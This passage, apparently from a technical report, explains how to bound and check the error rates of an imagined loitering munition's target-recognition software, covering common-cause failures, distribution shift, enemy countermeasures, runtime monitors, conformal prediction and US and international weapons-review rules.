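| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Once the chance of at least one error is close to 100 percent, the expected number of errors, n × p, is more useful. A campaign with 10,000 truck encounters is practically certain to include an error whether the error rate is 1 or 0.1 percent, but the system would declare about 100 trucks to be guns at the first rate and about 10 at the second.

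A commander may want a 95 percent chance that a campaign with 1,000 truck encounters passes without any error. The false-target rate then has to be about 0.005 percent or lower. Showing this with 95 percent confidence requires testing on about 58,400 trucks without an error, more than 58 times the number in the campaign. The ratio is the same for a campaign of any length, because the requirement treats the whole campaign as a single trial that must succeed 95 percent of the time. Few armies will test a munition on that scale, so a promise of an error-free campaign will nearly always rest on something other than testing.

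### One flaw in 200 munitions

These calculations assume that munitions err independently, but identical munitions run identical software. Suppose an army launches 200 a day, and each has a 1 percent chance of attacking a truck.

If the errors are independent, the munitions attack about two trucks a day. About 13 percent of days pass without an error, and fewer than 2 percent have six or more. Suppose instead that all the errors come from one shared flaw that is triggered on 1 percent of days. The trigger might be the first frost or a new kind of tarpaulin that the enemy gives truck drivers. On 99 days out of 100 there are no errors, and on the other day all 200 munitions attack trucks, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The average is still two trucks a day, and the error rate per munition is still 1 percent.

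Scharre (2016) recounts in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that on the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, the computers of eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line. The crossing was foreseeable, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software.

An ordinary trial can miss such a flaw. If testers fly all 200 munitions on one day and see no error, the usual formula gives an upper bound of 1.5 percent on the error rate. But for a flaw that depends on the day, they have run only one trial, and if the flaw appears on 1 percent of days, that trial had a 99 percent chance of missing it. Ruling out such a flaw takes 299 different days without an error. Salako and Muhammad found a related effect when they allowed for doubt about independence. As error-free results accumulated, worst-case confidence first rose and then fell toward zero, because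 a very long error-free run can also mean that conditions stayed easy throughout, as they might over ten thousand encounters in one dry summer.

Using different software in different munitions may not prevent shared errors, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, each version failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance.

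Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams share no ideas or mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one truck in 20 carries a tarpaulin, and each of two classifiers independently mistakes 20 percent of covered trucks for guns but never mistakes an uncovered one. Each then has a false-target rate of 1 percent. If their errors were independent across all trucks, both would be wrong about 0.01 percent of trucks. Instead, both are wrong about 0.2 percent, 20 times as many, because all their errors are on covered trucks.

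A second classifier that must agree before the munition attacks would still cut the false-target rate from 1 to 0.2 percent in this example, but the munition would miss more guns. A developer can't multiply the two error rates and claim 0.01 percent. The agreement rate needs its own trial, and shared failures can be too rare to show up in it. Butler and Finelli give the example of two programs that fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure, even though the programs fail together a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

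### Damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre argues that risk depends on both the probability of an error and what he calls damage potential, the harm that a malfunctioning system can do before a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on the warhead, the speed of attacks, the ammunition carried, the area within reach and the time until somebody notices and can act. Because a software flaw in one weapon is probably in all others of its type, Scharre adds up the damage potential of all those in operation.

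He compares four weapons that could use the same radar-seeking sensor and the same faulty software:

- HARM, a US missile, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that an operator has picked out. It has little chance to find a wrong target, and the operator can stop firing more of them.
- The Harpy drone searches a wide area for over two and a half hours. Each one can hit only one wrong target, but operators may be unable to recall those already in the air.
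- A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.
- The same drone with a person approving each target might still make a mistake, but the person could refuse the next attack.

The sensor and software could have the same error rate per encounter in all four weapons, so a claim about perception is not enough to rank the weapons by risk.

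Scharre acknowledges that people also make fatal mistakes, but argues that they make different ones, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same error at once. This protection is weaker when everyone has the same training and trusts the same screen, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. A supervisor also adds little protection if the weapon attacks faster than a person can understand what is going wrong.

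Limits on flight time and search area reduce the number of encounters. A munition that passes 10 trucks an hour, with a false-target rate of 0.1 percent per truck, has about a 2 percent chance of misclassifying a truck as a gun in a two-hour flight and 0.5 percent in half an hour. Keeping it away from a busy road also lowers the chance. Both limits also give it fewer chances to find a gun. Neither does much about a flaw shared across munitions that affects the first truck each one encounters.

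The important limit for a shared flaw is the number of munitions launched before anyone checks the results. If the army launches 20 at a time and a reconnaissance drone inspects what they hit before the next 20 take off, a flaw that affects every munition causes 20 wrong attacks instead of 200. A flaw that affects one munition in ten is harder to catch, because a group of 20 will show no error 12 percent of the time. Larger groups are more likely to reveal a flaw but put more trucks at risk, and every pause for inspection gives the gun crews time to move.

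## Setting the limits of use and keeping the weapon within them

A bound from a trial holds only for encounters like those in the trial. In use, the weather, the vehicles and the enemy all change. Engineers call a difference between the conditions of trial and use a shift, and some shifts weaken a reliability claim far more than others.

### New mixes and new objects

The mildest shift changes only how often each known condition occurs, and an evaluator can handle it by reweighting the error rates for each condition. This assumes that results within each condition follow the same pattern in testing and in use, as Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024) explain in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*. The weights also have to be right. Under an earlier bound that Bhattacharyya and Barber quote, if a planner expected 30 percent snow and met 50 percent, a method designed to be right 95 percent of the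 time could lose up to 20 percentage points, which would reduce it to 75 percent.

Reweighting cannot account for objects or appearances absent from the trial, because they have no measured rate to weight. Suppose the munition mistakes 3 percent of trucks for guns in snow, and a relief agency then brings in a new model of truck that it mistakes for a gun 30 percent of the time. If the new model makes up a fifth of the traffic, the false-target rate in snow rises to 8.4 percent, above the 5.8 percent bound from the trial. The cell would still be labeled "snow, daylight, steep angle", so the evaluator could not detect the change from the records.

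A shift can even change the correct label for an object. If the enemy starts mounting guns on ordinary trucks, an object with a truck's cab and wheels may now be a target, and labels from earlier trials are out of date.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. Repeatedly tuning the software against the European trials can overfit it to them, so it may do badly in the tropics even though its training data included tropical scenes. Training in many locations therefore cannot replace a trial in the place of use.

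### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Calculating a confidence bound means assuming that encounters in use are random draws from the same source as the test encounters. This is roughly true of weather, which doesn't change in response to the software's weaknesses, but not of an enemy, who looks for the cases that the software gets wrong.

Suppose 1 percent of the ways a gun can look from the air cause the software to miss it. Testers who sample from all the possible appearances at random will measure a miss rate of about 1 percent, and testing ten times as many guns will only make that figure more precise. If the enemy finds one of the bad appearances and gives it to every gun, the miss rate becomes 100 percent. The bound from the tests is correct for appearances sampled at random, but the enemy chose this one because the software misses it.

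The miss rate can rise even if the enemy does not understand the software. Suppose one gun in ten has a cover that makes the munition miss it 60 percent of the time, while the munition misses the others 5 percent of the time. The overall miss rate is 10.5 percent. If the munitions destroy every gun they recognize, 57 percent of the survivors will have the cover, and the miss rate against those survivors will be 36 percent. The rate would rise further if crews copied whatever survived.

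Disguise can also endanger civilians. When crews disguise guns as trucks, a developer can bring the miss rate back down by lowering the score threshold, but the software will then declare more real trucks to be guns. Decoys can lower precision, the share of declarations that are right. The enemy decides how many decoys to put out, and each one the software declares a gun lowers precision, even if the rates for real guns and real trucks stay the same.

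Some attacks alter an image in ways people cannot see. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, list such attacks among the known causes of error on images that otherwise resemble the training data. A check on the weather or image brightness would not necessarily catch them.

Testers can still measure the effect of a particular countermeasure. They can put one type of netting over 60 guns and calculate an ordinary bound for guns under that netting, but they can't calculate a bound for whatever the enemy may think of. The best available evidence about that comes from a team that tries to make the software fail, with a stated amount of time and level of access to it. An enemy could make the software perform at least as badly as it did in the team's worst result, and a better-informed enemy may make it perform worse.

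### The worst case outside the tested envelope

Let p be the upper bound on the error rate inside the tested envelope and ε the share of encounters that fall outside it. With no evidence about the outside encounters, the cautious assumption is that every one of them ends in an error. The overall error rate is then at most

(1 − ε)p + ε

With p = 1 percent and ε = 5 percent, this is 0.95 percent plus 5 percent, or about 6 percent. More testing inside the envelope hardly helps, since even software that made no errors there would leave 5 percent. Halving the share of encounters outside the envelope lowers the total to about 3.5 percent.

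Assuming that most outside encounters are errors, rather than all of them, changes the total little. In the Air Force test of 2021, the software was wrong about 75 percent of the time on data from a new sensor. Using 75 percent instead of 100 gives a total of 4.7 percent. Bhattacharyya and Barber's method also takes the strict approach, giving a group with no data an infinite score, which amounts to counting all its cases as errors.

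The result depends on ε, which is a forecast and can differ between trucks and guns, as the operating profile can. Gun crews who know the limits can try to stay outside them all the time. If they succeed, ε approaches 100 percent and the formula guarantees nothing about the miss rate.

A monitor that recognizes outside encounters and stops the munition from acting on them reduces the second term. If it stops a share d of them, the formula becomes

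(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − d)

With d = 90 percent, the total is 0.95 percent plus 0.5 percent, or about 1.5 percent. Almost all of the improvement from 6 percent depends on the 90 percent figure being correct.

### Can a monitor catch 90 percent?

If a monitor catches all 29 of 29 test cases outside the limits of use, the zero-error rule gives 95 percent confidence that its catch rate is above 90 percent. Testers can include fog, a new truck or a dirty lens, but the result applies only to the kinds of case they chose, and a monitor is most needed for the kinds nobody thought of.

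Recent results show that the catch rate can vary widely. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for AI on small devices. When set to wrongly flag about 1 percent of familiar images, it flagged 13.6 percent of images from an unfamiliar collection. In the formula, a catch rate of 13.6 percent would lower the total only from about 6 percent to 5.3 percent. The monitor flagged 76.2 percent of images with the strongest change in contrast, so a developer who had tested only contrast could have truthfully reported a catch rate of 76 percent. It flagged far fewer images with most other kinds of damage.

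Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach for which the software was designed. The second compared the brightness and three other properties of each image with those of the training images, and the third compared the software's internal values with those from its correct detections. Without a monitor, the software was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 images.

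| Monitor | Wrong images stopped, share of all images | Correct images stopped, share of all images | Error rate among images let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Software behavior | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors stopped 41 percent of all images, including nearly half of those the model got wrong. They caught 9.7 of the 20.2 percentage points of error, but stopping 41 percent of images at random would have caught 8.2, so most of the reduction in errors came from stopping so many images. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, and they conclude that these monitors stop too many images the model got right for use in safety-critical systems.

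They also damaged the images in various ways. The monitor for unfamiliar images rejected 99.8 percent of those with light random noise, whether the software was right or wrong about them. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the software's error rate nearly doubled, to 38.6 percent, but the monitor rejected only 19.4 percent of the images, about the same share as of undamaged ones. A catch rate measured on noise would therefore have greatly overstated the monitor's catch rate on blur.

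*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better engineering will not fix the usual methods for detecting unfamiliar objects, because they check whether the classifier is uncertain or its internal features look unusual, not whether the object is new. A classifier learns only the features that separate its known classes. When a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs, a common feature-based method scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the known classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features that best revealed one unfamiliar collection did worse on others, and larger models and more data did not remove the basic problem.

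A monitor that checks declarations also has nothing to check when the software makes none. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined a standard test of detectors on unknown objects and found that 59 percent of images in one part of it produced no detection, and that the usual scores left those images out. They also found that detectors located unknown objects more easily when these resembled known ones, but more often mistook them for known ones. Among unfamiliar objects, the munition is therefore most likely to attack a civilian vehicle that looks much like a gun.

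A claim can therefore include a monitor's measured catch rate for each named kind of shift. For all other kinds of shift, the cautious value of d is zero.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee on average

Abstention, in which the software declines to give an answer, has a firmer mathematical basis when the conditions are familiar. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels with a guarantee, without assuming anything about how the classifier works. For the munition, the set could contain "gun", "truck", both or neither. With a target of 95 percent, the procedure could run as follows.

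1. Testers fly past 199 vehicles that the developer did not use in training. For each, they calculate a strangeness value, which is 1 minus the score that the software gave the correct label.
2. They sort the 199 values and take the 190th smallest as the cutoff.
3. In use, the set includes every label whose strangeness is at or below the cutoff.

If the next vehicle comes from the same source as the 199, its strangeness is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 200th among them all. It falls in the first 190 places 95 percent of the time, so the set contains the correct label at least that often. The munition could attack only when the set contains "gun" alone.

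The guarantee is an average over all encounters. If 90 percent of encounters are in clear weather and 10 percent are in snow, a set that is always right in clear weather can be wrong half the time in snow and still reach 95 percent overall. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients but for none of those under 25.

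The guarantee is also an average over guns and trucks. On a road with 10 guns among 1,000 vehicles, a 95 percent guarantee permits 50 wrong sets, and all 50 could be trucks labeled "gun" alone. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, tested a single cutoff on email and found that the sets were wrong for 3.6 percent of genuine messages and 9.1 percent of spam. As a remedy, Vovk describes using a separate cutoff for each true label, which controls the equivalents of the false-target rate and the miss rate separately.

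For the munition, the cutoff would be calculated from trucks alone. Setting it at the largest strangeness value among 99 trucks limits the false-target rate to 1 percent on average over many calibrations. However, any one calibration has a 37 percent chance of producing a munition with a rate above 1 percent. With 299 trucks, that chance falls to 5 percent. The zero-error rule requires the same number of trucks for the same reason. The munition would then attack only objects that its software scores as less like a truck than any of the 299.

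### Why every condition can't have its own guarantee

Without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee for every exact combination of light, angle, distance and everything else in the image. Vovk proved this in a version of an earlier result by Lei and Wasserman.

Conditions such as distance vary continuously, so the exact combination the munition meets next has almost certainly never occurred in a trial. Around it there could be a narrow band of conditions, too rare to show up in the trial, in which everything that looks like a gun is a truck, or everything that looks like a truck is a gun. A method that makes no assumptions can't rule out either possibility. To guarantee that its set of labels contains the correct one at least 95 percent of the time in every condition, it must include each of "truck" and "gun" at least 95 percent of the time, almost whatever the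 camera shows. The set would therefore contain "gun" alone at most 5 percent of the time, even over a battery of real guns.

Barber and colleagues examined a weaker goal for numerical predictions, in which 95 percent accuracy must hold for every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. A method that is wrong in only 0.5 percent of all cases meets this goal trivially, because even if all its errors fall in one such group, it is wrong in at most 5 percent of that group. This method gives much wider ranges than one that only has to be 95 percent accurate on average, and they proved that no method can do substantially better.

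*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes three goals that no method can meet together: making no assumptions about the data, working with a limited number of cases, and giving a guarantee that holds in every condition. Regression across cells gives up the first goal. That may be reasonable, but a developer who offers a guarantee for "all conditions" without stating any assumption has promised something impossible or useless.

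### Groups named in advance

The theorem does not apply to a limited list of groups, or cells, such as "snow, daylight, steep angle", because each contains many encounters. Testers can calculate a separate cutoff for trucks in each cell, but a 5 percent limit needs at least 19 trucks per cell. If a cell has only 12, the method always includes "truck" among the possible labels, so the munition never attacks there, as it should when data are missing.

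Gibbs and colleagues extended the guarantee to overlapping groups, such as "snow" and "steep angle". Their basic method reaches the target in every group but may be more cautious than necessary. With 10 groups and 10,000 encounters, it exceeds the target by at most about 2 percentage points in a group that makes up 5 percent of encounters. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows groups defined by both the conditions and the true label, such as trucks in snow.

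Stronger guarantees tend to produce larger sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the sets from Gibbs and colleagues' method were much larger than optimal in its experiments. With larger sets, the munition would get "gun or truck" more often and so leave more guns alone. These guarantees also assume that each group looks the same in use as it did in calibration, so a new type of truck in the snow cell would invalidate a conformal guarantee as well as an ordinary bound.

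### Rules, fences, monitors and people

The easiest limits to enforce are those someone can check before launch. A crew can confirm the software version, clean the lens and read the forecast, and a rule can forbid launch if there is snow on the ground in the search area. Such rules do not depend on the perception software being right. They fail when the weather changes in flight, or when a crew under fire decides to launch despite a little snow.

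Geographic and time limits continue to work after launch. The navigation unit can compare the munition's position with a permitted area, and a clock can end the search after 30 minutes. But jamming may make the position unreliable, so the munition also needs a rule for what to do when its position is uncertain.

Simple sensors can check some operating conditions in flight, such as altitude, camera angle and light. Dario and colleagues note that most monitors of this kind apply written rules, which makes it possible to certify them. Monitors that analyse the image itself can detect problems that no written rule covers, but the evidence above gives little reason to rely on them for a single encounter.

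Monitors are more useful over many encounters. *TERMon* was designed to detect lasting shifts, and its figures show why these are easier to detect than a single unfamiliar object. If 20 munitions pass 200 familiar trucks, a monitor with a 1 percent false alarm rate will flag about two. If all the trucks were as unfamiliar as the images that it flagged 13.6 percent of the time, it would flag about 27. A commander who sees 27 flags can stop the next launch, even though most of the trucks raised no alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes using such signals to trigger retraining and a revision of the operating limits. Detecting lasting shifts does not help with a single disguised vehicle.

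Another option is to refer doubtful cases to a person. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for rescue drones that search for people in rivers. Each drone would estimate how well its vision works in the current conditions and ask an operator for help when the estimate is low. The paper limits the proposal mainly to tasks in which people have time to react. As a warning, it cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's software detected her six seconds before the crash and classified her in turn as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, but Uber had not designed the system to alert the driver.

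Operators can also receive too many requests. Suppose 200 munitions each pass 10 trucks an hour for two hours, for a total of 4,000 encounters. If their monitors referred 1 percent of these to a single operator, a request would arrive every three minutes on average. At the 41 percent rate of the three runway monitors combined, one would arrive every 4.4 seconds. In the rescue proposal, drones that can't get an answer act on their own best estimate until the operator is free. That is sensible when the worst result is following a floating log, but a munition without an answer should not attack. US policy for autonomous weapons likewise calls for ending the engagement or getting further operator input when a weapon can't stay within its limits.

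Holding fire is not always safe, because a missile defense system that abstains may let a missile through. When the imagined munition abstains, it only misses a gun, so its developers can set strict limits, provided that they count those missed guns in the miss rate. A developer who leaves abstentions out of the calculation can reach any accuracy by having the software answer only the easiest cases.

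### A complete reliability statement

The statement below is for the imagined munition, and every number in it is invented. The evaluator requires a false-target rate of at most 5 percent and a miss rate of at most 20 percent in every permitted cell. Because the results decide which cells enter the tested envelope, the eight bounds use the Bonferroni correction. This raises the bound for 6 errors on 200 trucks in snow from the earlier 5.8 percent to 7.5 percent.

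**Perception reliability statement: loitering munition (invented numbers)**

System: software version 4.2, camera model B, score threshold 0.80.

The claim is that both error rates meet their limits in the three permitted cells. All eight bounds in the table hold simultaneously with at least 95 percent confidence. Abstentions on guns count as misses.

| Cell (all in daylight) | Trucks declared guns | Rate, upper bound | Guns missed | Rate, upper bound | Status |
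|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, shallow angle | 2 of 400 | 0.5%, 2.2% | 2 of 100 | 2%, 8.7% | Permitted |
| Clear, steep angle | 4 of 400 | 1.0%, 3.0% | 4 of 100 | 4%, 11.8% | Permitted |
| Rain, steep angle | 6 of 400 | 1.5%, 3.8% | 6 of 100 | 6%, 14.6% | Permitted |
| Snow, steep angle | 6 of 200 | 3.0%, 7.5% | 9 of 100 | 9%, 18.6% | Excluded |

- Test basis: testers fixed the cells, numbers and threshold before the first flight and counted every flight. Within each cell, every encounter used a different vehicle, at sites the developer had never imaged. The guns were of three types. One truck in ten carried a tarpaulin, and the false-target rates may be higher where covered trucks are more common.
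- Excluded conditions: snow, fog, dusk, night, rain at a shallow angle, distances over 1,500 meters, other types of gun and any truck model on the attached list of untested models. The statement does not cover whether a gun is a lawful target.
- Enemy measures tested: under one type of netting, the software missed 18 of 60 guns (30 percent, with an upper 95 percent bound of 41 percent for this measure alone). It declared 22 of 40 decoys to be guns (55 percent, upper bound 68 percent). A team of five had the software for two months and found no measure with a larger effect. The statement makes no claim about other measures, and the miss rates in the table apply only to guns without concealment.
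- Use outside the limits: planners expect at most 5 percent of trucks to fall outside the permitted cells without anyone noticing. In the worst case, the overall false-target rate would then be 8.6 percent. This figure gives no credit to the image monitor, whose catch rate for untested conditions is unknown.
- Expiry: 12 months after the last test flight. The statement ends earlier if anyone changes the software, camera or threshold, or if intelligence reports a new enemy measure or a new truck model in the area.
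- Required action before launch: do not launch if the forecast or a local report puts any part of the search area outside the permitted cells.
- Required action in flight: if a sensor or monitor reports a condition outside the limits, or the munition loses its position or its clock, it must not attack. It flies to the agreed disposal area if it can navigate, and otherwise disarms its warhead and comes down.
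- Required action after a strike on a non-target: stop all launches of this software version until an evaluator has reviewed the case.

Ending the statement after any software change is strict, but it avoids arguments about which changes matter. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the US directive calls for a new review after a substantial update without defining "substantial". A developer who wants to exempt minor changes can list them in advance, with a test that each must pass.

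Excluding snow would keep the munition out of use for much of the winter, and a commander may press for a waiver. A new trial in snow could resolve whether to lift the exclusion. If the trial produced 24 errors in 800 trucks, the corrected bound would fall to about 4.9 percent and the snow cell could enter the envelope.

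## Checking a claim before approval and in service

The official who approves the munition normally sees a reliability statement only after the trials have ended. The official's reviewer can still find most faults in the statement by asking for the records behind the numbers and checking them in a fixed order. The order matters because each check can change the figures that the next one uses.

### Seven checks on one claim

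Suppose a developer claims that the munition's software is 98.5 percent accurate in winter, with an error rate below 1.7 percent at 95 percent confidence, based on 12,000 labeled images.

1. **The error and its denominator.** The developer's 1.5 percent is 180 wrong images out of 12,000, with guns and trucks mixed together. The images show 240 vehicles, 50 times each. Counted by vehicle, the software declared 8 of 200 trucks to be guns and missed 6 of 40 guns, so the false-target rate is 4 percent and the miss rate 15 percent. A claim fails here if the developer can't produce both rates.

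2. **The cells.** "Winter" turns out to mean 150 trucks on bare ground, with one error, and 50 on snow, with seven. The false-target rate in snow is therefore 14 percent. A condition too vague for another team to reproduce is a failure, and so is a set of cells that doesn't appear in a test plan dated before the first flight.

3. **The raw counts.** The flight logs show 54 passes over trucks in snow instead of 50. The developer dropped four because falling snow had blurred the images, which will also happen in use. Until somebody scores those four, the cautious count treats them as errors, which makes 11 in 54, or 20 percent.

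4. **The independence of the test.** The reviewer compares the vehicles and sites in the trial with those in the training images. Twenty of the 54 trucks appear in both. The software made one error on those and ten on the other 34, or 29 percent. A gap that large suggests that it has learned particular trucks.

5. **The bounds.** Ten errors in 34 give an upper 95 percent bound of about 45 percent. If the software turns out to have been right about all four blurred trucks, the bound is still about 32 percent. The developer's 1.7 percent came from treating every image as an independent trial.

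6. **The match to intended use.** The army wants the munition for a snow-covered front where trucks outnumber guns by 20 to 1. At a false-target rate of 29 percent and a miss rate of 15 percent, about seven of every eight objects it attacked there would be trucks. A claim can also fail this check because the area contains truck models or enemy netting that the trial did not.

7. **The action outside the limits.** The developer promises that the munition will alert its operator if conditions get worse, but nobody supervises this munition after launch. A sound claim states which condition ends the search, what detects that condition and what the munition then does, as the sample statement did. Testers should also have triggered the response in flight.

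The developer's arithmetic was correct, and part of the claim may still hold. One error in 150 trucks on bare ground gives a bound of about 3 percent, so if those trucks pass the same checks, the reviewer can recommend approval for bare ground and exclude snow. If a developer won't provide the counts and logs, the reviewer can't complete the third check and should recommend against approval.

### What US rules require

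*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon meets three requirements. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. It must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intends. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. It must also be robust enough to keep the probability and consequences of failure low.

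Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt when it defends a base, although Patriot's misclassifications contributed to the shootdowns of 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

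The directive sets no numerical error limit and does not require a confidence bound for each condition. It assigns one under secretary to oversee the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and it calls for a standard of testing that fits the possible consequences of an unintended attack. A program could therefore satisfy "sufficient confidence" with separate figures for every condition or with one average, depending on what the reviewing officials accept.

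Official descriptions of the directive can be stricter than its text. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it lets officials approve weapons that attack without further operator input. A reviewer should count an operator's veto as a safeguard only if the weapon under review allows one.

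The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, divides data into four sets. Developers train the software on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third, the test dataset, with the testers. The fourth, the independent test dataset, has no items in common with the others, and testers must withhold it from the developers. A figure from the test dataset may therefore come from images the developer has seen many times, so a reviewer should ask for results on the independent test dataset.

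Even the independent dataset may not be fully independent. Two photographs of the same truck are different items, so a developer could train on one and test on the other without breaking the rule. The manual also allows the dataset to contain synthetic data. For the munition, the reviewer would want the test to use different trucks and sites from the training data, as well as different images, and to count real and synthetic encounters separately.

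The test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, which is the share of real targets that the software declares. It need not include the false-target rate, but a reviewer who knows the numbers of guns and trucks in the test can work it out:

false-target rate = recall × (guns ÷ trucks) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

Recall of 95 percent and precision of 90 percent imply a false-target rate of 2.6 percent in a test with 100 guns and 400 trucks, but 42 percent in a test with 400 guns and 100 trucks. A developer who reports only recall and precision can make the software look much safer by adding guns to the test.

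The manual comes closest to conditional figures with the model card, a short document that it defines as giving test results "in a variety of conditions". Testers must also gather evidence across the full range of conditions in which the weapon will operate. But the manual sets no error limit and does not require developers to put a confidence bound on the result for each condition.

The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, until test methods for them mature. The imagined munition uses a classifier trained on labeled images, so the manual applies to it. A munition that used a generative model to describe the scene would fall outside the manual but remain subject to the directive. The Department also publishes guidebooks for testers, including one on AI-enabled systems from February 2025. Programs may decline to follow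 their advice, so even a numerical limit in a guidebook would not bind a developer.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report in which GAO, the congressional auditors, found that military AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and counter-camouflage.

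### Changes under way in 2026

These rules may soon change. The White House memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09, but no new version appears to have been published by early December. A reviewer should check which text is in force before citing it, and again each year, because the memorandum also orders annual reviews.

The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", which supports conditional claims. It defines robustness separately, as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including some that were not intended. A high robustness score is therefore not a reliability figure. The memorandum also called for standardized test methods for national security AI within 120 days, but officials may classify the methods. In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations,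 Nguyen and Horowitz say the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI.

Congress's defense act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the LawAI commentary on military AI legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft bill for 2027, which it finished on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and specify testing criteria. Weapons would have to allow human supervision and intervention, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

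These rules were still proposals in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The full House had passed its bill, but the Senate text was still the committee's version. The House bill also has a repository, but it would not collect failures. The House Armed Services Committee describes it as a central record of places where the military can test weapons, such as university and company facilities.

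The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for showing that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A smaller office could still read developers' reports, but it would have more trouble getting the evidence a reviewer most needs, which comes from flying its own trials over hundreds of trucks that the developer has never seen.

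### Weapons review and target verification

International law divides the task between the state that acquires a weapon and the people who plan each attack. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". States generally answer this for the weapon's normal or expected use. A table of cells suits this question because it can show that the munition is accurate enough over bare ground but not over snow, and the lawyers can then limit their approval to bare ground.

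Article 57 applies to individual attacks. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Britain and other states understand "feasible" as what is practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including military considerations.

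A weapon can therefore pass its review under Article 36 while a particular attack with it breaches Article 57. Suppose reviewers accepted a munition whose false-target rate in one cell has an upper bound of 4 percent. If a reconnaissance drone is already overhead and could check each vehicle within a minute, a commander who launches without using it will struggle to show that the munition's own software was the only feasible means of verification. If no drone can reach the area, the same launch may be easier to defend. Neither article specifies an acceptable error rate, and a munition's error rate does not determine whether a correctly recognized gun is a lawful target.

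The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense requires a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and a completed one before fielding. Britain has ratified it, and its Ministry of Defence also has a general directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, published in 2024. The directive covers AI systems throughout their lives and makes named officials responsible for their risks. A British reviewer has to work with both the protocol and the directive, because whether a use is permitted is a matter for legal review, while how well the software performs in that use is a matter for engineering review.

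A new treaty could add limits specific to autonomous weapons. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible instrument before their review conference in November 2026. A protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, so one adopted at the conference could not be in force by December 2026. National reviews remain the main check for now.

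### How low an error rate is low enough

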